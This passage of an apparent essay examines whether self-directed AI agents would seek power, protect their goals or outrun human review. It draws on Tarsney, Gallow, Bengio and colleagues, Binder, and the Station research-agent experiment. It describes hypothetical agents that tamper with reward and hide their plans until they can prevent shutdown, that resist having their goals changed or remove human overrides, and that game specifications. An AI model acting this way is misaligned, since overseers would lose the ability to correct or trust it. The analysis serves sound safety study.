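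But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can be convergent even in the weak sense. In an example with four possible outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with anything except one disaster prefers the first position, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. We can't say which position random agents will usually choose without knowing which type of agent is more common.

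The problem mostly disappears when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent in the model would want that power unless it already expected to do very well or had to give up a lot to get it. So the result applies most to a single agent far more capable than everyone else, and much less to one agent among many rivals.

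An agent can also have power, in Tarsney's sense, without taking it from anyone else. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, as people and an agent that didn't share their goals presumably would.

### Does a random goal favour power?

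Gallow (2024) gives the best-developed reply in *Instrumental Divergence*. Gallow starts by distinguishing having something from pursuing it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow in many ways, but trying to become one would take too much time and would probably fail. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk.

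Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random, but adds the assumption that how much the agent likes one possible world is independent of how much it likes another. In a one-off choice between any two actions, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is leaving it alone.

Some biases appear when an agent makes a series of choices. Suppose an agent is offered five prizes, one per day, and the game ends when it takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, there is an 80% chance that it will wait on the first day. More generally, Gallow finds that agents with random desires lean towards actions that leave them more choices later. They also lean towards keeping their present desires and, if the desires follow a normal distribution, towards actions with more certain results.

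None of these biases is quite a bias towards power or survival. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette, which kills it one time in six and otherwise offers the same choice again. Other things equal, the random agent is more likely to play roulette, because it leads to more choices. The biases can also conflict. In a reply to a critic, Gallow admits to not knowing which bias would be stronger when an early action opens up more plans but makes their results less predictable.

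The even odds between two actions weaken the convergence argument less than they seem to. Even if any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one, most of the best plans can still start with the same step, such as earning money. The independence assumption is also unrealistic, because an agent that likes one world will probably like another that is almost identical. But dropping that assumption means deciding which similarities matter to the agent, which requires knowing something about its goals.

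Thorstad raises a deeper objection to this way of reasoning, aimed at an earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. As *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains, Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as its average value across a wide range of reward functions, and prove that the best policies for random reward functions tend to move towards high-power positions. Being shut down is one permanent state, while staying on leads to many, so shutdown rarely ranks first. If staying on leads to three permanent states and all rankings of the four are equally likely, shutdown ranks first only one time in four.

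Thorstad asks what would happen if designers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland had 97 states and staying outside it led to three, the same counting argument would put the agent's favourite state in Dreamland 97% of the time. Designers would then have an easy way to make agents safe, unless a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland as much the same thing, in which case counting states is not a good way to predict what agents want.

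This objection seems logically correct to me, but as it stands it doesn't answer the ordinary case for premise 2, which is that money and computing power help with many goals people might actually give an agent.

Real goals aren't drawn at random either, because designers and training shape them. Thorstad argues that an agent with a reasonable ability to learn values is unlikely to end up with an arbitrary reshuffling of the right ones. When an agent sets its own goals, people can usually read the rule it uses to choose them, even if they can't predict the next goal, so they know more about its goals than they would if the choice were random.

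### The route through reward

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on reinforcement learning rather than random goals. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the total reward it expects in the future. In the theory, whatever computes the reward is outside the agent's world. But for a general-purpose agent that can use computers, the reward is a number in a computer's memory, and a capable enough agent might be able to change it.

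Overwriting that number would give the agent the maximum reward at every step, which it would rarely get by doing the task as intended. To keep getting that reward, the agent would also have to stop people from switching it off or repairing the program. Until it could do that, its best strategy would be to behave well and hide its plans. Bengio and colleagues compare the agent to a bear cub that does tricks for fish. Once the bear is grown and realises it can take the fish, it has no reason to do the tricks.

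They also expect trouble even if nobody tampers with the agent, because survival and power help with most tasks. Telling the agent to avoid unacceptable behaviour may not be enough, because nobody can list all such behaviour in advance. A more capable agent will also be better at finding the gaps in the list.

The tampering argument is strong if the agent aims at total future reward, but training may leave it aiming at something that only coincided with reward. Bengio and colleagues describe such a case themselves. An agent that earned reward for collecting a coin in a video game learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin usually was, and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else. The agent had learned the wrong goal, but that goal gave it no reason to tamper with its reward.

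An agent that writes its own goals could cheat more simply, by choosing trivially easy ones. Rewarding learning progress would prevent this, but an agent seeking that reward could fail on purpose and then improve. Neither trick requires power over people, but an agent that relied on either would have a reason to stop people from fixing the flaw it exploited.

### Which goals give a reason to seek power

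The convergence argument starts from final goals and predicts instrumental subgoals. It applies much less to practice goals, which an agent soon drops. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 points an hour on average. It could instead spend ten hours gathering resources, earning nothing, and then earn 0.9 points an hour. If it cares only about a goal that it will drop after an hour, gathering resources is pointless. If it wants as many points as possible over 1,000 hours, gathering them brings 891 points instead of 500. Gathering resources brings more points over any period longer than 22.5 hours.

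If the agent adds up its successes over the full 1,000 hours, it would accept up to a 44% risk of immediate and permanent shutdown to get the resources. Oversight that caught it more often than that would make the attempt not worth the risk. The agent's incentive to seek resources depends on the period over which it adds up its successes, not on how often it changes its practice goals.

No part of CURIOUS adds up successes in this way when it plans. Its policy learns to reach the current target within a short attempt, and separate code uses a formula to pick the next kind of goal. Voyager comes closer because its instruction is to find as many diverse things as possible. No number of discoveries completes that instruction, so better tools are always useful. In Minecraft, this only leads to better pickaxes, but a similar instruction would give an agent with a bank account and a laboratory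 a lasting reason to want more money and equipment.

Setting its own goals can even strengthen an agent's reason to seek power. Turner's definition of power averages value over possible goals. For an agent with one fixed goal, that average reflects only an observer's ignorance of the goal. But an agent that expects to pursue many goals, and wants to succeed at whichever ones come up, has a direct interest in positions that are good on average, because they prepare it for goals it hasn't thought of yet.

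### A drive that rewards control directly

Some intrinsic motivations reward control itself, so there is no need to argue that power would be useful for something else. *Empowerment* measures how much information an agent's actions can carry about its future state. If A is the agent's action, or sequence of actions, and S′ is the state it ends up in, then

empowerment = max I(A; S′),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that someone who saw the final state would learn on average about the action. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could spread its choices among the available actions. When each action has a certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. Four outcomes give log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and one outcome gives log₂ 1 = 0.

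| Situation | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| The agent can go to any of four rooms | 2 bits |
| Every action leads to the same room, or the agent is switched off | 0 bits |
| The agent ends up in a random room whatever it does | 0 bits |
| A key opens four more rooms, making eight | 3 bits |
| The agent picks one of four rooms, but half the time a person sends it to a fifth room instead | 1 bit |

The random room shows that an agent with this drive wouldn't get stuck in front of television static, because it can't control the static. In the last row, a person who overrules the agent half the time cuts its empowerment in half. This is more worrying because the drive gives the agent a reason to remove that person's control, even though nobody gave it a harmful goal.

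People can also increase an agent's empowerment, since someone who fetches whatever the agent asks for adds to the outcomes it can bring about. The measure counts distinguishable outcomes regardless of their importance, so a choice among four songs scores the same 2 bits as a choice among four cities to black out. The danger of this drive therefore depends on which states the designers include and how far ahead the agent looks.

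Empowerment ranks every position, and Tarsney proved that no convergent measure of power can do this. In the earlier example with four outcomes, the ability to rule out any one outcome gives about 0.42 bits of empowerment, and the ability to raise any one to a probability of 1/2 gives about 0.21 bits. An agent that wants only one particular outcome would choose the second ability, but an empowerment-driven agent would choose the first because it seeks control for its own sake.

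### Would an agent protect its final goal?

The usual list of convergent subgoals includes keeping one's own goals unchanged. The reasoning, which critics call the *finality argument*, is that an agent judges every action by its present final goal. If it adopted a different goal, it would stop working towards the present one, which would then probably go unachieved. On this reasoning, a rational agent will keep its final goal and resist anyone who tries to change it. If this is right, designers could rely on an agent to keep a good goal, but they would find it very hard to correct a bad one.

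Gallow's analysis partly supports this. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose A or B, or change its desires, in which case it will certainly choose A. If each of these three outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a two-in-three chance that it keeps its desires. But Gallow also describes an agent that wants to press the left-hand button as often as possible, when pressing the right-hand button is what gives its future self that same desire.

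If an agent wants to press the left-hand of two buttons, and each press makes it want to press the right-hand one instead, it can't pursue its goal without letting the goal change. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* goes further and argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

The finality argument also covers only changes that an agent chooses. Further training can change an agent's goals whether or not it would have agreed.

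The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig objected in 2020 that a general intelligence might well revise its final goal, because a goal isn't separate from an agent's understanding of the world. For example, an agent told to make as many paperclips as possible has to decide whether something still counts as a paperclip when no paper or people are left. As the agent learns more, its answer may change, and so may its behaviour, even if the wording of the goal stays the same.

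Totschnig's other reason is that an agent with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are, including that a goal needs some value or principle to justify it. The agent would then adopt whatever goal seemed valid to it. Totschnig concludes that we needn't fear an AI that turns the universe into paperclips, but also that we can't hope to keep a superhuman AI under our control.

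The point about meaning is convincing, especially for goals in ordinary language, such as "serve humanity". The point about justification is weaker. An agent could understand that people consider its goal pointless and still have no motive to give it up. Even if it did revise the goal, the new one could be as bad for people as making paperclips.

### Four ways for goals to change

Herd, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, describe four ways in which an agent's effective goals could change as it learns or modifies itself:

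| Type of change | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift | The agent comes to value new things | A person learns to like mushrooms |
| Representation drift | The agent's concepts change, so the same goal covers different things | A person decides that cows count as pets and deserve the same protection |
| Motivation hacking | The agent deliberately edits what it finds rewarding | A program rewrites its own reward system |
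| Representation hacking | The agent deliberately makes its goal appear fulfilled | An agent that values rabbits simulates them instead of looking after real ones |

Designers could stop motivation drift by hard-coding the agent's goals, but this can make the drift in its concepts worse, because the agent couldn't use its growing intelligence to work out what the designers had meant. An agent that set out to make people happy in ordinary ways might decide, as it learned more, that forcing heroin on them better fitted the coded definition of happiness.

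A more human kind of motivation, in which things associated with a reward become rewarding in themselves, offers some protection against this. Herd and colleagues mention a Christian who loses their faith but still believes in helping the poor, because that value no longer depends on the belief that first supported it. But such an agent can also drift towards new values, and may be more inclined to hack its own rewards.

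Motivation hacking is easier to prevent in principle. If an agent predicts the results of each plan and judges them by its present goals, it will reject a plan to rewrite those goals, because the predicted future doesn't achieve them. Herd and colleagues warn that predicting the results of every action and line of thought could take too much computing power. They suggest letting the agent choose its thoughts by quicker methods while evaluating its actions in full. Preventing representation hacking also requires defining goals so carefully that a simulation can't satisfy them.

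Each type of change calls for a different check. To catch motivation drift, overseers have to keep testing what an agent values. To catch representation drift, they have to test how it applies familiar goals to unfamiliar cases. To guard against hacking, they have to limit the agent's access to its own reward system and check its reports of results against other evidence.

Motivation drift is another way that changing goals could lead an agent to seek power. People first want money for what it buys, and some end up wanting it for its own sake. If an agent's motivation worked the same way, resources or control that it first sought as a means could become final goals, and it would keep seeking them after the original purpose was gone.

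Revision could still go well. An agent that started with a crude goal and some concern for people might come to understand better what they wanted, much as people sometimes improve on the morals they grew up with. This is more likely if its concern for people doesn't rest on a single belief or definition, and if people can reverse a bad revision. But the finality argument suggests that an agent that had just adopted a new final goal might resist having the old one restored.

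## The case that machine-made science and industry would outrun human review

An agent could escape people's control by producing more than they can check, even if it doesn't seek power. Suppose a company gives an agent a laboratory and asks it to find useful materials. The agent chooses its own research goals, because nobody knows in advance which experiments will be useful. One result, perhaps a longer-lasting coating for batteries, leads to several further goals. Some results become products, and the agent plans the factories, mines and power stations needed to make them. People check what they can at each stage, but the work grows faster than the number of reviewers, so they check a shrinking share of it.

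The number of projects could grow quickly. If each project leads to an average of 1.5 others worth pursuing, one project leads to about 58 in the tenth round. Money and computing power limit how many an agent can pursue at once, but having more goals to pursue doesn't increase the number of human reviewers.

### Why the agent would direct its own research

Barnett and Gillen wrote *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (2024) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety. They argue that an AI can't do major new science, on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer, unless it keeps learning. It can't start such a project with all the facts and skills it needs, because some of them are still undiscovered. Scientists on the Manhattan Project had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling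 for calculations too hard to do exactly. Hodgkin and Huxley could work out how nerve cells carry signals because someone had noticed that some squid have nerve fibres thick enough to hold an electrode.

Human overseers could decide what the AI should learn next, but they would have to understand both the problem and the gaps in the AI's abilities. Research would then not go much faster than human research does now. If the overseers instead ask the AI what it needs to learn and approve the answer without understanding it, the AI is in effect directing itself. Barnett and Gillen grant that the overseers could still block anything obviously harmful.

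This learning makes the results of earlier safety tests less reliable. If a test finds that an AI can't break into computers, the result may no longer hold after the AI has spent months picking up programming skills for its research.

The AI's apparent values can change too. Barnett and Gillen imagine training an AI to solve puzzles and giving it a low reward whenever it hacks the program that checks its solutions. Training might make the AI unwilling to cheat, or it might give the AI a false belief that hacking doesn't work. The false belief would produce the same behaviour until the AI learns that hacking can work.

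The point about abilities is hard to dispute, and Sheth and colleagues made a similar one about agents that rewrite their own instructions. The point about values is more speculative, because Barnett and Gillen describe a way training could go wrong but don't show how often it does. Still, a long record of good behaviour is less reassuring if that behaviour might depend on a false belief and the AI's job is to discover new facts.

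### Twenty reviewers and 500 proposals

Suppose the agents at one company produce 500 proposals a day, and 20 reviewers check five each. The reviewers get through 100, a fifth of the total, and the backlog grows by 400 a day. After 30 days it has reached 12,000, and a new proposal will wait 120 days for review. If the agents start producing 1,000 proposals a day, the same reviewers cover only a tenth.

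The danger depends on whether the agents need approval before they act. Suppose 1% of proposals are dangerous, so that five dangerous ones arrive each day. If every proposal needs approval, all five wait in the queue. The backlog is expensive but not dangerous in itself, although the company will be tempted to tell reviewers to spend less time on each proposal. If the agents can act without approval and reviewers check a random sample, about four of the five go through unchecked.

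Hughes and colleagues also consider open-ended systems more dangerous when they act immediately. Without direction, such a system may make *dual-use* discoveries, which can do harm as well as good. A poison recipe in an unread report harms no one, but a system that also runs a laboratory could make the poison the same day. The systems they knew of in 2024 worked in narrow simulations, but Hughes and colleagues expected the danger to matter more as AI moved into the real world.

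They also warn about feedback loops like those behind flash crashes, in which market prices collapse within minutes. Governments would have to adapt their rules quickly, and often after the fact. Governments that acted early would know little about a new technology, but by the time they learned more, it might be too entrenched to remove.

Requiring approval for everything also limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, ten of which are human review. If an AI did everything else instantly, the project would still take ten days, a tenfold speedup. Barnett and Gillen are concerned with systems that speed up research about 30 times. At that speed the whole project, including any human work, would take just over three days. A laboratory that kept its ten days of review would move at a third of that speed, and a less careful competitor could overtake it.

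Scientific publishing already has a problem of this kind. Researchers share papers on the server arXiv, usually before peer review, and volunteer moderators screen the submissions. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, monthly submissions more than doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then almost doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 for every 100 papers.

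On 1 October 2026, arXiv introduced a temporary cap on submissions while it improves its moderation. Each person may submit two papers a month and have three active at a time, and rejected papers count towards the total, according to Avasthi (2026), who opposes the cap. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap applies to each person, so total submissions can keep rising if more people submit papers. SocArXiv, a similar server for the social sciences, had already turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Philip Cohen (2026), writes that the pause was meant partly to ease pressure on moderators.

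These papers mostly pursue questions that people chose. Avasthi argues that this makes the work human science, however much AI speeds it up, and complains that the moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record. That limit is a result of requiring approval. But the number of papers is a poor measure of scientific progress, since arXiv introduced the cap partly to deal with low-quality AI-generated work. Reviewers can therefore fall behind even when science isn't speeding up much.

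### What a computer can check

Software can do some of the reviewing. If it settles 450 of the 500 daily proposals on its own, people have 50 left, which is half of what the 20 reviewers can handle. But the share that software must settle rises as the number of proposals grows. If N proposals arrive each day and people can check 100, that share is at least 1 − 100/N.

| Proposals a day | Share that software must settle | Mistakes a day if software gets 1 in 10,000 wrong |
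|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 5,000 | 98% | 0.5 |
| 50,000 | 99.8% | 5 |

Mathematics suits automatic checking best, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about the 3-SAT problem. In 3-SAT, you have n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that involve up to three variables each, and you have to decide whether any combination of values meets all the conditions. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c greater than zero. The new algorithms need 2^o(n) steps, meaning the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n.

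According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's algorithm on 16 October without human input. The model produced 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words). If a token averages three-quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 700 hours to read them all. Nobody has to read them to know that the result is true, because Lean can verify the result from the finished proof alone.

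People still have to check that the Lean statement means what they think it means. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked this for OpenAI's result. The Lean statement gives a weaker bound than the paper's main theorem, but it correctly expresses the intended result and is strong enough to refute the hypothesis.

People can also know that a proof is correct without understanding it. The page for Anthropic's paper lists human understanding of it as "some parts". OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's new manuscripts "raw research data", and OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to study them.

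OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reported on 21 September that one internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. OpenAI had started training the model 24 days earlier, so it averaged more than four a day, a pace that surprised the company's own mathematicians. In October, OpenAI published 722 papers, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). An expert who spent a week on each would need almost 14 years to study them all.

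People set the goals in these cases too. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems to work on, and computer scientists had posed the Exponential Time Hypothesis about 25 years before AI refuted it. The cases support the claim that AI can produce results faster than people can understand them, but they aren't examples of agents choosing their own research goals.

If agents did choose the goals, reviewers would have more to do. Computer scientists already knew why the Exponential Time Hypothesis mattered, but a reviewer given an agent's own question would first have to understand it and decide whether it mattered. Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system could end up pursuing obscure theorems or useless proteins. They want such systems to point people to unexpected and important results, which would help reviewers decide where to spend their time.

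Computers can't check the answers in much of science. Barnett and Gillen point out that choosing a research direction involves many small judgements that take a lot of work to verify. If an AI recommends a direction that leads nowhere, its overseers can't easily tell whether it made an honest mistake, since good researchers reach dead ends too. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a newsletter about mathematics and AI, reported in November that AI's ability to translate proofs into a form that computers can check is changing mathematics. This helps mathematicians check proofs but doesn't help them choose what to prove.

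Automatic checks may also fail to test what matters for safety. A proof checker can confirm that a method of breaking an encryption system works, but it can't determine whether the method should be published. A simulation might correctly predict that a drug will attach to its target without predicting that the drug will damage the liver.

### From discoveries to factories

Many discoveries have no immediate use in industry. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm beats trying every combination only if a problem has at least 2^131071 variables and conditions, while the observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. The refutation changed theoretical computer science, but nobody can build a faster machine with it.

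*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that industry could grow very quickly even without new discoveries. The paper assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. An AI that can do every remote job could also operate robots, so factories would no longer need human workers. At present, there is little reason to build many more factories than people can staff. Factories could keep expanding if they could also make the robots that staff them.

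Suppose 100 machines can build 110 new ones in a year, while ten wear out. If the owners use all the new machines to build more machines, they have 200 after a year, and the number doubles again the next year. If half the new machines go to other uses, such as building homes, 145 are left to build machines after a year, and doubling takes a little under two years.

Binder does a version of this calculation for the whole economy, using 2017 US government data on what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The growth rate is the fastest at which these industries could expand together, given what each needs from the rest. It measures growth in physical output, not in the economy's money value.

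| Binder's assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Factories reinvest everything they produce | About 1 year |
| The same, with delays for construction | Well under 2 years |
| Factories reinvest half | 20 months |
| Solar, batteries and nuclear power replace fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 |

The first years would be slower, because the necessary robots and factories don't exist yet. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would grow from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years.

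At these speeds, ordinary reviews would be slow compared with the changes they are meant to control. If output doubles every year and a safety review takes two years, the economy is four times as large when the review ends, and rules based on its earlier state might no longer suit it.

But reviewers can handle copies more easily than new processes. If a company builds 1,000 identical factories, regulators can review the design once and then inspect the sites. Binder's estimate assumes production methods stay as they were in 2017, so the growth it describes could consist largely of copies. But Binder expects technology to change after a few doublings, when AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones.

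The growth Binder describes doesn't require agents to choose their own goals either, because companies and countries would reinvest to keep up with their rivals. Binder is more worried about what people would do with the factories. A government that no longer needed its citizens as workers, taxpayers or soldiers would have less reason to listen to them. A country with a two-year head start could also produce four times as much as its rival, including weapons.

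### What would slow the chain

Physical experiments limit how fast research can go. If researchers want to know how a material behaves after a year in seawater, they may have to leave it there for a year. Barnett and Gillen accept that research has many bottlenecks, and that removing one leaves the next in place. They conclude that an AI could speed up research dramatically only if it could deal with almost every kind of bottleneck. This does not show that anyone will build such an AI.

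A better answer is that agents could run many slow experiments at once. If a laboratory starts three year-long experiments every day, it gets no results for a year and then three a day. Reviewers gain a year to prepare if the agents tell them what they are starting, but after that, results arrive as often as they would if each experiment took an hour.

Industry also needs equipment that takes time to build. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that output had been doubling every six months. At that rate, it would reach about 500,000 a year after two and a half years. Epoch AI finds that the supply of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a robot's joints move accurately, would currently limit output to about that level. Output of robots of all kinds has been doubling only about every three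 years.

Even ten million humanoids a year would be 20 times as many as that ceiling allows. Epoch AI expects the ceiling to rise as suppliers respond to demand. Binder points out that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, which would give investors good reason to fund more gearbox factories. Those factories would still take time to build, and Binder agrees that total output would take several years to double at first.

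People may also keep doing some of the work. Binder answers that if people still have to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. Review could be one of the tasks that people keep. With 20 times as many reviewers, the company in the earlier example would have 400 and could check 2,000 proposals a day. But if the number of proposals doubled every year from 500, it would pass 2,000 after two years, and many of the new reviewers would need longer than that to learn the subject.

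Businesses and governments usually take years to adopt new technology. Binder considers this delay minor compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the question is whether an industrial explosion will ever happen, but a few extra years could make a large difference to the people who have to train inspectors and write safety rules.

Governments could also slow the growth on purpose. Binder expects regulation to delay it but not to stop it, because factories would move to places with looser rules and the countries that allowed them would become much richer. This is a stronger argument against a permanent ban than against a review of a few months, since a short delay gives companies less reason to leave. But if output doubles every year, a country that waits six months before it starts will have about 71% of the output of a rival that didn't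 wait, and that ratio will hold for as long as both grow at the same rate.

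## The case that designers' choices and present limits contain the danger

Slow experiments and scarce gearboxes would hold back any agent, however able. People who think the danger is manageable also make two arguments about the agents themselves. The first is that designers build the whole process that gives an agent its goals, so the goals stay within limits that people chose. The second is that present agents are bad at picking goals, and an agent that spends its time on trivial questions won't transform science or industry. The two arguments are independent. If agents became excellent at picking goals, the second would fail, but designers might still be able to keep the goals within limits.

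### What designers decide in advance

Designers write the goal-selection rule and choose the environment and the actions the agent can take. The robot arm in CURIOUS could never have set itself the goal of leaving the room, because its four kinds of goal all concerned a gripper and two cubes. POET could make its obstacle courses harder but couldn't replace them with a swimming race.

Designers can also steer agents by using a language model to identify goals that people would find interesting. The idea started with *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), which tackles the problem that an agent guided by learning progress can keep improving forever at things that aren't worth learning. A household robot, for example, could keep practising slightly different arrangements of the silverware and get better at each one. Researchers had tried to write formulas for what makes a task interesting,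 but agents often satisfied them with trivial variations.

OMNI instead uses a language model to pick out interesting tasks. The prompt describes the environment and lists the tasks that the agent already does well, and the model labels other tasks as interesting or boring. If it labels a task boring, the system multiplies that task's share of practice by 0.001. Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones that only required more of the same (such as collecting seven pieces of wood), and 1,023 extremely hard ones.

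Suppose the agent is improving equally fast on all the interesting and boring tasks, and not at all on the hard ones. Choosing tasks by learning progress alone would give the interesting ones 15/105 of the practice, or 14%. OMNI would give them 15/15.09, or 99.4%, if the language model sorts every task correctly. In Crafter and two other simulated worlds, OMNI did better than both learning progress alone and random choice.

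This supports the structural argument, since it lets a designer describe in ordinary words where a search should go. But people find many dangerous things interesting, including explosives and lock-picking. Molinaro and colleagues' findings also suggest that language models don't fully share human tastes.

A designer could also ask the model which goals are dangerous. Suppose an agent has 100 possible goals and ten are dangerous. If the model identifies all ten and the system multiplies their shares of practice by 0.001, together they get about 0.01% of the practice. If the model misses one, that goal alone gets 1.1%, about 100 times as much. The filter's safety therefore depends almost entirely on which dangerous goals it misses, and a stricter penalty for the ones it catches would hardly help.

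### Does fixing the rule fix the behaviour?

The same rule can produce very different goals because its inputs are the agent's surroundings, abilities and past results. In the worked example of CURIOUS's formula, the agent turned away from goal B once its progress there levelled off, even though the formula had not changed. To predict what such an agent will do next, a designer has to predict its abilities, which the training is meant to change.

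Designers can answer that they don't have to predict the next goal as long as they can limit it, as they did with POET. That limit came from the environment and the actions available in it, not from the selection rule, so the structural argument has to depend mostly on those two things.

Limiting an agent's actions works well when they are few and simple, but it is much harder when the agent can write and run its own code. A designer can check ten commands in an afternoon, but there are 10²⁰ ways to combine them into a plan of 20 steps, and the harm may lie only in the combination. Opening a customer's file and sending an email are each harmless, but an agent that does one after the other may have leaked the file.

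Cutting an agent off from the internet removes many of these combinations. It also makes the agent much less useful, since an agent confined to a simulation can't run a laboratory or order parts for a factory. The structural argument is therefore most convincing for systems like POET and CURIOUS, which few people fear. It is weaker for agents that act in the world, unless designers can find limits that prevent harm without blocking useful work.

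### Solving a problem and choosing one

The argument from ability depends on a distinction between two skills: solving, which is reaching a goal that someone has already stated, and choosing, which is deciding which goals deserve the effort and when to give one up. A person can be very good at one and poor at the other, like a student who gets top marks in every exam but can't find a thesis topic.

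*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* gives a small example in which two AI models had to make an image classifier train faster. They improved on their starting point by about 23%, mostly by cutting the training short. Both considered starting the training on smaller images, the idea that let Anthropic's Claude Fable break the record. Claude Opus listed it as a candidate, but neither model tried it. They could presumably have written the code, so they lacked the judgement that this idea deserved a test.

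It is difficult to test how well agents choose goals because there is no answer key. Researchers can get around this by giving agents a question that people have already answered, hiding the answer, and seeing how far the agents get. People still choose the main question, but the agents choose the rest, including which hypotheses to try, which experiments to run and which results to follow up.

### Six agents with no score to guide them

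Du and Chung (2026) ran the most encouraging test of this kind in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* Their system, Station, simulates a small research community. Six agents (three running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5) pick their own research directions, run experiments, send each other mail and publish papers in a shared archive. During a run of 300 rounds, they have no internet access, no human help and no score showing how well they are doing.

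Du and Chung worried that agents without a score would drift towards easy questions, so they added two kinds of guidance. Each researcher submits a proposal to an agent called the Supervisor and must then stick to it for a set number of rounds unless something makes the work impossible. Every 50 rounds, each researcher must also stop for "Meta Reflection" and answer questions about its own work, such as whether a human expert would find it new and important. At the end, a separate agent reports the findings in about 8,000 words.

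The three main tasks came from papers that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had selected for talks. Before any run started, Du and Chung divided each paper's findings into ten to twelve smaller ones. A report earned credit for a finding only if it stated something substantially similar and gave evidence. GPT-5.5 graded the reports, and a human expert who graded blind largely agreed with it.

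| Research question | Findings to recover | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an AI trained on a box-pushing game make plans internally? | 11 | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple hidden structure? | 12 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How does a network with a memory represent time? | 10 | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
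| Average | | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

In OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, one agent assigns work to others. AI Scientist-v2 also coordinates its research centrally. The ranges cover versions built on three different language models. Both systems had as much time for experiments as Station.

Station did worst on the question about memory, an example of what Du and Chung call the *streetlight effect*, which means studying what is easy to study instead of what matters. The name comes from an old joke about a man who drops his keys in the dark but looks for them under a streetlight, where he can see better. The original paper explained how networks store and forget information. Nobody had given Station's agents a score, so instead of explaining the networks' memory they often tried to improve it, which gave them a number to raise.

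Du and Chung tested the added guidance by removing both parts of it and repeating the task about planning. Recovery fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, and the average research project shrank from 67 rounds to 55.5. The agents' performance fell most on experiments that alter the game-playing AI's internal plans to see whether its behaviour changes. Such experiments build on earlier findings, so an agent that keeps switching topics won't get to them.

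The comparison had only three runs with the guidance and three without, and because both parts were removed together, we can't tell which one mattered. Even without them, Station recovered three times as much as the best rival version on that task, so most of its advantage must come from something else, perhaps from having several independent researchers who follow different hunches. The result still gives the structural argument some support, because people redesigned the environment and the agents then pursued different goals for longer.

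The agents also proposed 24 projects on planning that didn't overlap with the original paper's findings. Du and Chung asked one of that paper's authors to rate them out of 5, and 18 of the 24 (75%) scored 1 or 2. The author thought they focused on minor details that would reveal little about the main question. The sample is harsh because it excludes every proposal that led towards something the paper had found, and those were presumably among the better ones. The ratings also come from one person, who had already decided how to approach the question. Still, they suggest that the agents' good ideas came mixed with many poor ones.

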